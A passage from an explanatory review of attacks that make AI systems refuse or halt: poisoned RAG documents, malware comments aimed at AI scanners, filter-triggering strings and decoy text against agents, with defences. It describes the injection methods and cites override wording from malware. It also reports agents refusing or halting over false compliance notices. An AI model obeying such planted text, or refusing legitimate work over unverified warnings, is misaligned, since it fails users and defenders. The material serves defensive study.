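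Shafran and colleagues had left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. An attacker who knows the retrieval model can group similar questions and write one document for each group. Suo and colleagues covered 4,232 HotpotQA questions with 785 documents this way, and GPT-4 still failed to answer 79% of the questions. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed 100 planted texts at up to 2,000 questions on unrelated topics. They report success rates above 90%, with refusal as one of several goals an attacker could choose. Each text still covered only up to 20 questions on average, so this falls short of a single document that blocks everything.

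### Retests on newer models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (May 2025) repeated the three jamming methods on GPT-4o mini in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the instruction blocked 85% of answers, model-written text blocked 87%, and the search blocked 59%. Model-written text had been the weakest method a year earlier, and it probably did better here because this benchmark allowed several planted texts per question. On HotpotQA, the model-written texts got a retrieval score of 1.00, which is possible only if all five retrieved documents were planted, so GPT-4o mini had no genuine evidence to weigh against them.

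The attacks nearly stopped working when the database held many more documents with the correct answer. After a moderate expansion, no jamming method blocked more than 13% of questions on any dataset, and after a larger one the maximum was 5%. The genuine documents mostly kept the planted ones out of the top five. A fact on a single web page is therefore probably much easier to suppress than one on fifty.

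Another attack from 2025 tries to discredit the competing documents. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, a Chinese-language benchmark, planted a false safety warning which claimed that the retrieved documents were badly distorted and that the safe course was not to answer. They call this "white" denial of service, because the text looks well-intentioned. (Contradictory documents can also prolong a model's reasoning, which costs money even if the answer arrives.)

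The most thorough retest is from 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested the search method, MutedRAG and the false safety warning, along with a new attack called TabooRAG, on nine models, with 200 questions from each of three datasets. They also ran each attack behind Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that rejects new documents if they look like prompt injections. On Natural Questions, the attacks blocked these shares of answers:

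| Attack | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with Prompt-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming by search | 63.7% | 27.6% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| False safety warning | 40.8% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

MutedRAG has largely stopped working on GPT-5.2, which rarely responds to the planted question. The search method has lost about two thirds of the effect it had on Llama-3-8B. The false warning scores low in this table mostly because the system retrieved it for only 36% of the questions. When the system did retrieve it, GPT-5.2 declined to answer roughly 70% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the system always retrieved the warning, it blocked 87.7% of answers. Prompt-Guard cut that to zero because the warning contains an instruction.

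TabooRAG, Li and colleagues' own attack, contains no instruction. The planted document attaches an invented risk to the subject of the question. For a question about someone's identity, for example, it might describe a court order protecting that identity. The model treats this as background that makes answering improper, so it declines. An attacking model drafts the document and tests it on a stand-in RAG system until the stand-in retrieves it and refuses to answer. The attacker then plants the document in the real system without having queried that system.

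These documents also transfer between models, unlike the gibberish of 2024. Those tuned against Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of answers on GPT-5.2, and the lowest rate for any pairing of the nine models was 42.3%. GPT-5.2 wrote most of the documents, judged the replies, and was also a target, which could partly explain the high blocking rates on it. But when five weaker models wrote the documents from scratch, GPT-5.2 still failed to answer between 42% and 66% of the questions. The nine targets included no Claude or Gemini model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ten models a year earlier, Claude resisted planted text much better than the others, especially text meant to produce a false answer.

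### Are safer models easier to jam?

Shafran and colleagues argue that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming. They reason that models score higher on safety benchmarks when they decline doubtful requests, and that jamming exploits the same tendency. Their main evidence comes from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that combines measures of toxicity, privacy, robustness and other qualities. Of the three 7B models they could compare, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and the least toxic output, and it was the easiest to jam.

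A comparison of only three models is weak evidence. If safety and jamming were unrelated, the same model would still top both lists one time in three. One of the three was also a fine-tuned variant of Mistral, not the version that Shafran and colleagues had jammed. Llama-2-7B also ranked safest on two other benchmarks, SALAD-bench and ALERT, but the remaining models ranked differently. On a fourth benchmark, SafetyBench, Llama-2-7B scored below the Vicuna models in some of the evaluations.

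The details do not fit the explanation very well either. The search jammed Llama-2-7B almost as often with a reply about missing information (58 to 65%) as with a safety refusal (63 to 72%), and caution about harm has no obvious role in replies about missing information. This model also lost up to a fifth of its answers when the planted document merely repeated the question. It may decline readily whenever its documents are cluttered.

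Another possible explanation is that models differ in how readily they follow planted text. MutedRAG works only if the model accepts the forbidden question as its task and then refuses to answer it. GPT-5.2 would surely refuse to explain bomb-making if a user asked, yet MutedRAG blocks few of its answers. Li and colleagues found signs of this difference inside five open models. They scored how far each prompt pushed a model towards refusing, using a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues had identified. On Llama-3-8B, MutedRAG's documents moved many prompts close to or past the point that separates harmless requests from harmful ones. On the more capable models, most prompts with MutedRAG documents stayed on the harmless side, while many with TabooRAG documents crossed that point on all five models.

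Liang and colleagues found that lighter models such as Baichuan 13B were safer than the GPT series and DeepSeek across four kinds of attack. They suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to the planted content. If so, greater capability would make a model more vulnerable to some attacks, regardless of its safety score.

The best support for a link with safety training comes from Li and colleagues' analysis of which questions fail. Among documents that the system had retrieved, those that blocked one model tended to block models from other developers. For any one model, results from the other model families could be used to distinguish blocked questions from unblocked ones about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that safety-trained models share criteria for refusing. The models could also share standards of evidence, since the analysis counts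 abstentions along with refusals and some invented documents are probably more convincing than others.

The evidence is fairly good that attackers can exploit safety training, and that one document can do this in many models. The evidence for the claim about safety scores is much weaker. None of these studies tested it directly by giving copies of one model different amounts of safety training and then trying to jam each copy.

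### Defences

One common filter measures perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Ordinary prose has a low value and gibberish a high one. Other defences reword the user's question so that it no longer matches the planted copy, retrieve more documents to dilute the planted one, or train the model to ignore instructions in its data. Their results depend heavily on the attack:

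| Defence | Jamming by search | MutedRAG | TabooRAG on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Average of 291 for blockers, 16 for clean documents | Clearly higher than clean documents | Overlaps with clean documents |
| Rewording the question | Mostly 2–16% of answers blocked | Rises from 94.7% to 97.1% (GPT-3.5) | Natural Questions 76% to 74%, MS MARCO 69% to 44%, HotpotQA 95% to 95% |
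| Retrieving more documents | From five to ten: 66% to 51% (Llama-2-7B), 39% to 26% (Vicuna-7B) | Success rises | Success rises |
| Training against injection (SecAlign) | 5–20% | Not tested | Not tested |

Rewording questions causes some failures even without an attacker. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the system stopped answering 5 to 14% of questions after GPT-4 Turbo reworded them, though it started answering a similar share. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo translated a question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, and the system explained Passover. Rewording the documents instead brought jamming below 10%, but an operator would have to rewrite the entire database.

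Shafran and colleagues tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 20 questions per setting. Both methods separate instructions from data in the prompt. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains an injected instruction, and SecAlign also trains it to make the wrong response less likely. StruQ sharply reduced jamming by explicit instruction on two of three models, but jamming by search increased in eight of nine settings. SecAlign reduced both kinds of jamming to 20% or less. However, it may also make a model ignore some legitimate instructions, and it would not obviously help against TabooRAG, which gives the model no instructions.

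Some redesigned RAG systems did much better in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. InstructRAG, which has the model write out a rationale from the documents, cut the success rates of the three jamming methods from 85%, 87% and 59% to 7%, 0% and 0%. AstuteRAG, which weighs information by its source, did about as well, as did TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system uses its documents. These results are for the older attacks on GPT-4o mini.

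Li and colleagues found no defence that worked consistently against TabooRAG. Asking the model to verify its refusal changed almost nothing, because the planted document gives it a plausible reason to refuse. A classifier trained on fake news lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 76% to 54% but hardly changed it on MS MARCO. Running Prompt-Guard on every retrieved passage slightly increased the success rate on two datasets, possibly because it removed genuine evidence but kept the planted document.

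Published results on perplexity filtering vary with the setup. Shafran and colleagues found a wide gap in perplexity between blockers and clean documents, yet in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark a perplexity filter stopped almost none of the attacks, even those the search produced. The cut-off may be one reason, because a score can separate two groups well on average and still catch few attacks if the operator sets the cut-off badly.

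Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that this happens with other filters too. They reviewed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that at least eight used planted texts containing the target question word for word, which gives a filter an easy clue. When they deleted the question from one standard set of planted texts, the system still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. TrustRAG's first filtering stage caught every planted text in a medical database, but it missed 83% after Kumar and Sahaym padded the texts with shuffled words to the length of ordinary documents.

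Those texts were meant to produce false answers, but the problem also applies to texts meant to block answers. The blockers in the 2024 study and in MutedRAG's basic version also begin with an exact copy of the question, whereas TabooRAG's documents begin with a paraphrase. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine documents the filter rejected at the setting its designers would use. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, TrustRAG's first stage rejected about 24% of genuine documents, and a filter that strict can leave a question unanswered even when there is no attack.

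## Malware text that makes AI scanners refuse to read on

Security teams use language models to read suspicious files because a model can often identify what disguised code does when a fixed detection rule cannot. Malware writers can therefore include text meant for the model, much as an attacker can by planting a document in a RAG system.

Malware authors first used such text to claim that their files were harmless. An early case is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It includes a comment telling AI models that the script only generates prime numbers, though none of its code does so. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a review for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) found the same comment in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Koi, another security company, described a package that imitated a popular tool for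 checking JavaScript code and stole the keys and passwords in a developer's environment. The package also contained text meant to persuade scanners to pass it, but whether this fooled any of them is unknown.

In 2026, attackers began planting text that gives the model a reason to refuse.

### From Hades to GuardBreaker

On 8 June 2026, researchers found malicious code in a new version of ensmallen, a Python package for machine learning on graphs. The release was part of a wave of infected packages, known as Hades, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library from which developers install Python code. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, published that month by the security company Socket, added 23 package versions to the 37 Socket had reported over the previous weekend. Six of the packages were real bioinformatics tools. Others had names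 one typo away from those of popular packages, such as "rsquests" for "requests". The malware stole cloud credentials, SSH keys and the tokens developers use to publish packages, which it could use to infect more packages.

The main malicious code was a JavaScript file that opened with a long comment. JavaScript skips comments, so the text did not affect the program. The comment consisted of fake system instructions and material that AI providers' policies forbid. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, it included a claim that the model was running in an unrestricted mode without safety guidelines. SC Media reported that it included requests for help producing biological and nuclear weapons.

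StepSecurity, which also analysed the campaign, gave a different account, saying the text instructed the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring security report. Both companies list the same version of ensmallen, so they were probably analysing the same or related attacks. They may have stressed different parts of one long comment, or the attackers may have varied the text between packages. One comment could contain both kinds of text, and the attacker would gain whether the model refused to read on or classified the package as clean.

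In mid-June, Socket reported on a package on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, that combined prompt injection and comments meant to trigger safety refusals with a flood of tokens. ESET, a Slovak security company, describes what is probably the same package. Before the malicious script, its main file repeated tens of thousands of times a phrase that chatbots often use to agree with people.

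This flooding can work even if the model does not refuse. If the phrase takes up five tokens, 40,000 repetitions come to 200,000 tokens. A scanner whose model has a smaller context window has to shorten the file or report an error. If the scanner keeps only the beginning, the model receives only the repeated phrase, and any verdict it gives is based on the wrong part of the file.

The third case came from an attack on a target in Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, from 31 August, reported that ESET had found a script with a comment asking for help to build a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually attacks the transport and energy sectors and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The script was meant to download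 MATCHBOIL, a program that only UAC-0099 uses and that installs further malware.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among the target's defences. This is plausible, since the group had also checked for common analysis tools in other recent attacks, but it is evidence only of the attackers' intent. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that no public report identifies a model or security product that GuardBreaker got past. Socket's report on Hades likewise explains what the comment could do to a badly built scanner but doesn't name one that failed.

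Fetterman reports that Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text meant to influence AI analysis. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Even these are unreliable, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, so an attacker has little reason to leave it out.

### A clean verdict and no verdict

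An attacker can make a model refuse to analyze a file without convincing it of anything about the file. To get a clean verdict, the attacker would have to make the model accept, or at least repeat, a false claim, and the model might treat a file that is labeled harmless in its own text as suspicious. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, an article for the security company JFrog, makes this distinction about an npm package from the same family of worms as Hades. The package opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems and contained no request for a clean verdict.

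A refusal helps the attacker only if the rest of the pipeline treats it as a clean result. Suppose a program asks a model to list anything suspicious in a package and blocks the package if the list has any entries. A harmless package produces an empty list. If the program only checks the reply for entries, it treats a refusal as an empty list too, and installs the malware even though the model never called it safe. Engineers call this failing open, as when an electronic door unlocks in a power cut.

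Refusals can let many malicious packages through even when the model is accurate. Suppose a scanner receives 1,000 malicious packages, 200 of which contain text that always causes a refusal, and the model correctly flags 95% of the rest. If the scanner treats refusals as passes, it misses those 200 and another 40, or 24% in all. If it sends refusals to another check instead, the model wrongly passes only 40 packages, and the other check handles the 200 that were refused.

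Missing Hades even once could be very damaging. StepSecurity found that the malware installed a background service that tested the stolen GitHub token every minute and tried to delete the user's files if someone had revoked it. Security teams normally revoke stolen credentials as one of their first steps.

The planted text came first in the file, but a filter that checks the whole input would react to it wherever it appeared. Cohen thinks attackers put it at the top to target agents and other scanners that read a file in order, since these may stop before reaching any code.

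### One file in several settings

Cohen gave the same malicious file to several models in the ways that people normally use them: in chat apps, through a provider's programming interface (API), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer. These were the results in June 2026:

| Model | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every setting tried, including Claude Code | Blocked |
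| Gemini | API | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chat app | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT | Not specified | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Not specified | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | Local | Identified the malware and the planted text |

Gemini's split result suggests that the model could recognise malware, and Cohen attributes the difference to safety filters. The best evidence for this is that the models pointed out the suspicious code, the attempt to disguise it and even the planted text on screen before the filter blocked their answers and the unfinished analysis disappeared.

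This also means the attack worked less completely than Cohen suggests in saying that not one line of the file gets read. In those cases the model had read the file and begun to report on it. A scanner that receives the answer as the model writes it could save the partial text and pass it to an analyst. A half-finished warning about disguised code is a good reason to look further, though it is not a reliable verdict.

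Cohen does not say how many times each setting was tested or which model versions were used. If Claude was run once in each of three settings and its filter fired at random half the time, all three runs would be blocked one time in eight. The two Gemini settings might also have used different model versions, so the filter might not be the only difference between them.

A more serious gap is that Cohen reports no test of the same file without the planted text, which would have shown how much of the effect came from that text. Filters also look for malware, and this file contained plenty of it, so the code itself could have caused some of the blocks. For Claude, the policy category that Anthropic reports with a block could have helped show whether the text or the code caused it.

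The successful settings may also have had filters. ChatGPT may well have had one that judged the file correctly, or one that checked the answer and found nothing dangerous in it. The test supports only the conclusion that some, but not all, combinations of model and filter can read such a file to the end and explain what is wrong with it.

### Short strings that set off a filter

Researchers showed that attackers could exploit false alarms in safety filters well before malware authors tried it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, describes a search for short strings that would make a filter reject almost any harmless request.

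Their attacker does not plant text in a file for a scanner to read. The attacker alters the prompt template on the user's own computer, perhaps through a software flaw or by tricking the user into adopting a malicious template. The user's program then adds the string to every request it sends. If $u$ is a harmless request, $t$ the original template and $t'$ the altered one, the attacker wants a filter $f$ that outputs 1 for unsafe text to behave like this for as many requests as possible:

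$$f(u\oplus t)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(u\oplus t')=1$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. The search begins with an openly harmful request, $a_0$, and repeatedly replaces or deletes tokens. It looks for a string $a$ with a low value of

$$L(a)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(m\oplus a),\text{unsafe}\big)+w_1\,\mathrm{len}(a)^2+w_2\,\mathrm{sim}(a,a_0)$$

The first term is small when the filter is likely to label the harmless requests in the set $M$ as unsafe. The other terms penalise strings that are long or still resemble the original harmful request, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ weight these penalties. The search therefore tends to produce a short, fairly meaningless string that still triggers the filter.

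In the white-box version of the attack, the attacker knows the filter's internal parameters and can calculate which replacements are promising. In the black-box version, the attacker can only send text and look at the replies. Zhang and colleagues tested both on questions about general knowledge, programming, mathematics, logic and reading. The targets included Llama Guard, Meta's series of open safety filters, and chat models that refuse through their own training. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier. With no restrictions on vocabulary, the attack made them reject these shares of harmless requests:

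| Target | Attacker's access | String after the request | Before it | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | White-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
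| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The white-box strings in this table averaged between 22 and 56 characters. Banning a list of toxic words made them longer but barely less effective when placed after the request. On Llama Guard 3, the success rate with the ban was still 97.6%.

The attack was much less effective on commercial models. Strings tuned on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was less affected because it reasons, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not normally write out its reasoning before answering. It may have been better at recognising that a meaningless string attached to a maths problem is not a request for help with a crime.

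They tested two existing defences against the white-box attack. One randomly changes the text to try to break the attacker's finely tuned string, and the other adds text optimised to counteract it. The defences reduced the attack's success rate to around 40%, but they also left the filter doing little for safety even without an attack. In some versions, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and rejected more than 10% of ordinary ones.

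The results apply only partly to malware scanning. The attack worked best on short requests, whereas a malicious package may contain a huge amount of disguised code, where 30 or so characters could easily get lost. That might be one reason the 2026 attackers used blunt requests about weapons instead of optimised strings. They also had less need to be subtle, because a comment in a malicious file does not have to go unnoticed by the user whose requests it blocks.

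### Strict filters or careless pipelines

Cohen argues that making a model more cautious also gives attackers a more reliable way to disable it, much as Shafran and colleagues argued about jamming. A stricter filter blocks more harmless text along with the dangerous kind, and an attacker can search for text that it wrongly blocks. One reader made a similar point in the comments on *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), which relayed Socket's finding. The reader argued that if people can always find a way to get harmful text past a filter, they can presumably always find text that the filter will catch, and expected an arms race.

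The Llama Guard results seem to support Cohen. Averaged over Zhang and colleagues' seven white-box settings, the attack's success rate rose from about 76% on the first version to 93% on the third. But these versions differed in more than strictness, and the other models do not fit the pattern. Vicuna was the easiest to attack although it was not especially strict, and GPT-4o was the hardest despite its extensive safety training. A filter's ability to interpret an alarming phrase in context may matter more than its caution.

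The opposing view is that refusals are normal and any pipeline that cannot handle them is at fault. A model can also fail to answer because of a network fault or an overly long file, and a careful engineer would not treat either failure as evidence that a package is safe. On this view, planted text about weapons exposes an existing mistake in the pipeline. Most advice from security companies, including Cohen's, takes this position.

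The argument that the pipeline is at fault for missed detections is convincing, because no filter setting can make it safe to treat a missing verdict as a clean result. But even with the pipeline repaired, the security team still loses the model's analysis of exactly those files whose authors wanted to avoid it, and has to pay for another check. If the filter reacts every time, anyone can cause this loss by adding a paragraph of text to a file.

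Providers could reduce these refusals, but they can't simply exempt text inside files from their safety filters, because someone who wanted real help with a weapon could then put the request in a code comment and ask the model to follow it. A filter that examines the model's answer might work better. An answer that explains how a program steals passwords, and notes that the program also contains a planted request about weapons, doesn't help anyone build a bomb. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen apparently produced analyses of this kind in Cohen's test.

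### What defenders advise

The main rule is that a refusal should not be counted as a pass. Cohen recommends recording it as a null result and sending the file to static analysis (which examines code without running it), a sandbox (an isolated computer where it can run safely) or a person. BugsToday says the same of any file an automated system declines to process. ESET extends the rule to any missing output, so it also covers cases where the context window is flooded.

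Another common piece of advice is to mark the file clearly as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Fetterman describes this as treating text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This should help against text that instructs the model to report the file as clean. It is less likely to help when a separate filter scans the entire input, because the developer's markings are meant for the model and may not affect the filter. In Cohen's test, Claude's filter fired no matter how the file reached it.

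Older detection methods still work because they do not interpret English text. The package in Cohen's study supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and do not need to run, yet it ran a program on installation. It also decoded and executed a huge disguised string. Either behavior would justify an alarm without any AI. Socket makes the same point about Hades, listing pattern-matching rules, tests for unusually random data and monitoring of program behavior among the methods that the comment does not affect.

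The planted text can itself give the malware away. Fetterman notes that it has to be in plain text for the model to read it, so defenders can always detect it, but that may be too optimistic. A simple search would find a request for a nuclear weapon in a script, and the request would not stop the search as it might stop an AI scanner. But the search would probably miss the strings that Zhang and colleagues produced under their ban on toxic words. Some harmless files also contain alarming language, including the test data for safety filters, so a match is better treated as a reason to inspect the file than as proof of malware.

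ESET recommends comparing the output of several models and combining it with other methods. Cohen's results partly support this, because a scanner that used both Claude and a local Qwen model would have received one complete analysis. If planted text fooled each of two models 35% of the time and their failures were independent, it would fool both about 12% of the time. In practice the failures would probably overlap, and the attacker could include different text for each model. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security that some of the additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

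Sending every refusal to a person gives attackers another weakness to exploit. ESET warns that they could steer AI agents towards steps that need human review and take advantage of the delay. For example, someone could upload one malicious package among hundreds of harmless ones containing the same planted text, leaving reviewers with a long queue. Running refused files through a sandbox before human review would keep most of them out of the queue.

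No provider appears to have announced a change to its filters in response to these attacks. Anthropic's removal of its test string, which also turned up in malware, did not affect filters that react to the subject of a text. Cohen expected the results to shift as providers adjusted their systems, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. Loosening the filters would hurt some defenders, who now plant similar text to halt attackers' AI agents.

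## Decoy text that halts AI agents in mid-task

An agent carries out a task through a series of tool calls, and text in any of the replies can make it stop partway. The user may be left with a flight but no hotel. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested text written to stop agents as they handled simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The benchmark pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to produce 629 test cases.

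### Five texts meant to stop an agent

The decoy texts were a plain request to stop, swear words, a captcha to solve, a request to send an offensive email, and a warning that the tool's reply contained illegal material that could bring a felony charge. The benchmark's standard attack, which gives the agent a malicious goal, kept the agent from completing the user's task at least as often as any of them.

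Debenedetti and colleagues show this comparison only as a bar chart without exact values, but they do give figures for injections with a goal. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Planted text | Attacker's goal met | User's task failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.0% |
| A to-do note | 3.7% | 32.8% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| Wording from InjecAgent, an older benchmark | 5.7% | 31.5% |
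| An "important message" signed with the user's name | 47.7% | 49.9% |

Three of the four wordings hardly raised the failure rate, so giving decoy text a goal is not enough to derail an agent. The one that worked was written to look like a message from the user, with a request to do something else first. When a version of it used the wrong name for the user, the attacker's success rate fell from about 46% to 23%. A captcha or a string of swear words lacks the apparent authority of a user's request, so the agent can ignore it and continue its task.

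An agent that accepts a new goal also makes extra tool calls and may never return to the user's task. The scoring could also account for some of the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved only if the attack had no side effects, so a hijacked agent that completes the user's task can still be scored as failing.

One defence left more tasks unfinished than the attack did on its own. A small classifier checked every tool reply for injections and aborted the run if it found one. This cut the attacker's success rate to 8%, but the agent finished only 21% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 50% without the classifier. Repeating the user's request after every tool call instead raised task completion to 67%, although an attacker who expected this could also tell the agent to ignore later instructions.

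### A false compliance notice

Agents from 2026 stop for an official-looking warning at least some of the time. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted a notice stating that an item was under an urgent compliance hold in documents and other text fields. The notice was labeled as unverified and from an outside source, and the official records showed no restriction.

Xiao ran 51 tasks with and without the notice and counted how often an agent finished a task only when the notice was absent. In a second round, Xiao added a system prompt with an instruction to stop at any sign of risk.

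| Model | Halted, ordinary prompt | Halted, cautious prompt | Clean tasks finished, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% |

Some of these failures would have happened without the notice. If GPT-5.4 finished any task with probability 0.71, whatever the text, chance alone would produce the pattern in 0.71 × 0.29, or about 21%, of the pairs, which is half of its 41.2%. The same calculation for Gemini gives only 4%, so its jump to 86.3% is almost certainly real. Gemini also finished just as many clean tasks under the cautious prompt as under the ordinary one, so a developer who tested only clean tasks would have seen no downside to the added caution.

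In one run, DeepSeek reported that the notice contradicted the file's metadata, which listed the file as approved with no restrictions. It still treated the notice as authoritative and stopped.

Agents may respond more to alarming language than to the risk itself. In a smaller test, Xiao described a legal hold on a document either in capital letters with many prohibitions or as a plain record of the court case. The agent was supposed to stop in both cases. DeepSeek stopped for all seven alarming notices and none of the seven plain ones. The other two models tended to do the same, but DeepSeek showed no such difference on document-publishing tasks, and seven tasks are too few to be conclusive.

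A better prompt recovered much of the lost work. It told agents to check a warning from an untrusted source against official records or the content itself before stopping, and each record had a label showing how far to trust its source. On 15 document tasks, the completion rate with the false notice present rose from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. On publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied the labels, and a real system would need a reliable way to produce them. Forging a label on the notice made little difference on the document tasks, apparently because the agents also checked the official record.

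### A decoy secret in a cloud account

Defenders can use such text against an attacker's agent. Security teams already plant canaries, which are decoy files or passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use raises an alarm. Cox (2026) explains in *Context bombs* that the alarm may come too late. In an earlier test, the best AI agents took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes.

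Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, tested in *Context Bombs* (July 2026) whether a canary could also stop the agent. The researchers built an Amazon cloud account with roughly 300 resources that looked like a company's production system. They deliberately misconfigured it to open ten attack paths, from harvesting passwords to taking over the whole account. They then gave five models low-privilege access keys and told them to explore fully, do as much as they could without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where possible.

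In the baseline runs the account held no decoys. In the others it held one decoy secret, whose value was a short text on a subject that triggers refusals. There were 152 runs in all, with these results:

| Model | Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Average of all five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
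| Average of all five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

The decoy text was most effective at preventing the worst outcomes. An agent could finish a minor step, such as moving from one role to another, before it found the decoy, but taking over the account nearly always required enough exploration to find it. Every run that completed an attack path also raised an alert.

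If the runs were spread evenly, each model had about 15 with the decoy and 15 without. A model with a true success rate of nearly one in five could still fail all 15 attempts, so the zeros for Opus and Gemini do not prove that the text always works. But the drop from 93% is far too large to be chance.

### Topics and providers

Text on dangerous biological subjects stopped Opus and Gemini. For the three Chinese models, Tracebit had the most success with Chinese-language text on subjects politically sensitive in China. The company mostly avoided text about hacking, since an agent that reaches the decoy has already hacked without refusing.

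The split probably reflects what each provider filters. Western AI companies work hard to block help with biological weapons, and companies operating in China have to keep their services within the state's limits on political speech. In one halted DeepSeek run, the provider's service returned a message that the content posed a risk. Tracebit says it reached the Chinese models through Chinese providers, so an attacker who ran one of these models on another company's servers might avoid the filter that stopped it here.

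A defender doesn't normally know which model an intruder is using, so decoy text on a single topic stops only some attackers. Planting both kinds of text would be simpler than identifying the model, but identification may be possible. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make an agent write text or fill in forms to get what it is looking for, and identified which of 15 models the agent was using about 90% of the time.

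### Dilution by a long context

Most strings that cause a refusal when sent alone don't cause one in the middle of an attack. Tracebit attributes this to dilution. The alarming text makes up most of a bare prompt, but by the time an agent opens the decoy, it has usually accumulated tens of thousands of tokens of commands and results.

A simplified picture of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, shows how large the effect could be. Attention uses a softmax to divide a fixed total weight among the tokens. Suppose the planted text has 50 tokens, each scoring $s$ higher than the $n$ other tokens in the context. Its share of the weight is

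$$\frac{50e^{s}}{50e^{s}+n}$$

With $s=2$, the planted text gets 65% of the weight among 200 other tokens and 0.9% among 40,000. The drop may be less steep in real models, which have many attention heads, some of which can pick out a striking passage from a very long text. A filter that scores the whole conversation could face a similar problem.

Dilution may not be the only cause. By mid-attack, the context also contains a long record of the model working on its task, and the alarming text appears as the value of a stored secret, so it looks like data rather than a request. This would explain why it often helped to add standard injection techniques, such as urgent notes addressed to the AI or punctuation that seems to close off the data. Tracebit did not test the causes separately.

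The decoy's position works in its favour. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections worked best near the end of a tool's reply, where the standard attack succeeded up to 70% of the time. A secret's value is short, so the planted text can fill most of the reply, and it is the newest text in the context when the model generates its next step.

To find strings that still worked despite dilution, Tracebit had an agent do routine maintenance in a small simulated account where it would come across candidate texts. Most candidates failed, and only the best went on to the full test. The results therefore apply to strings selected for particular models, and an update to a model or its filter could stop those strings from working.

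### Separating the text from the decoy

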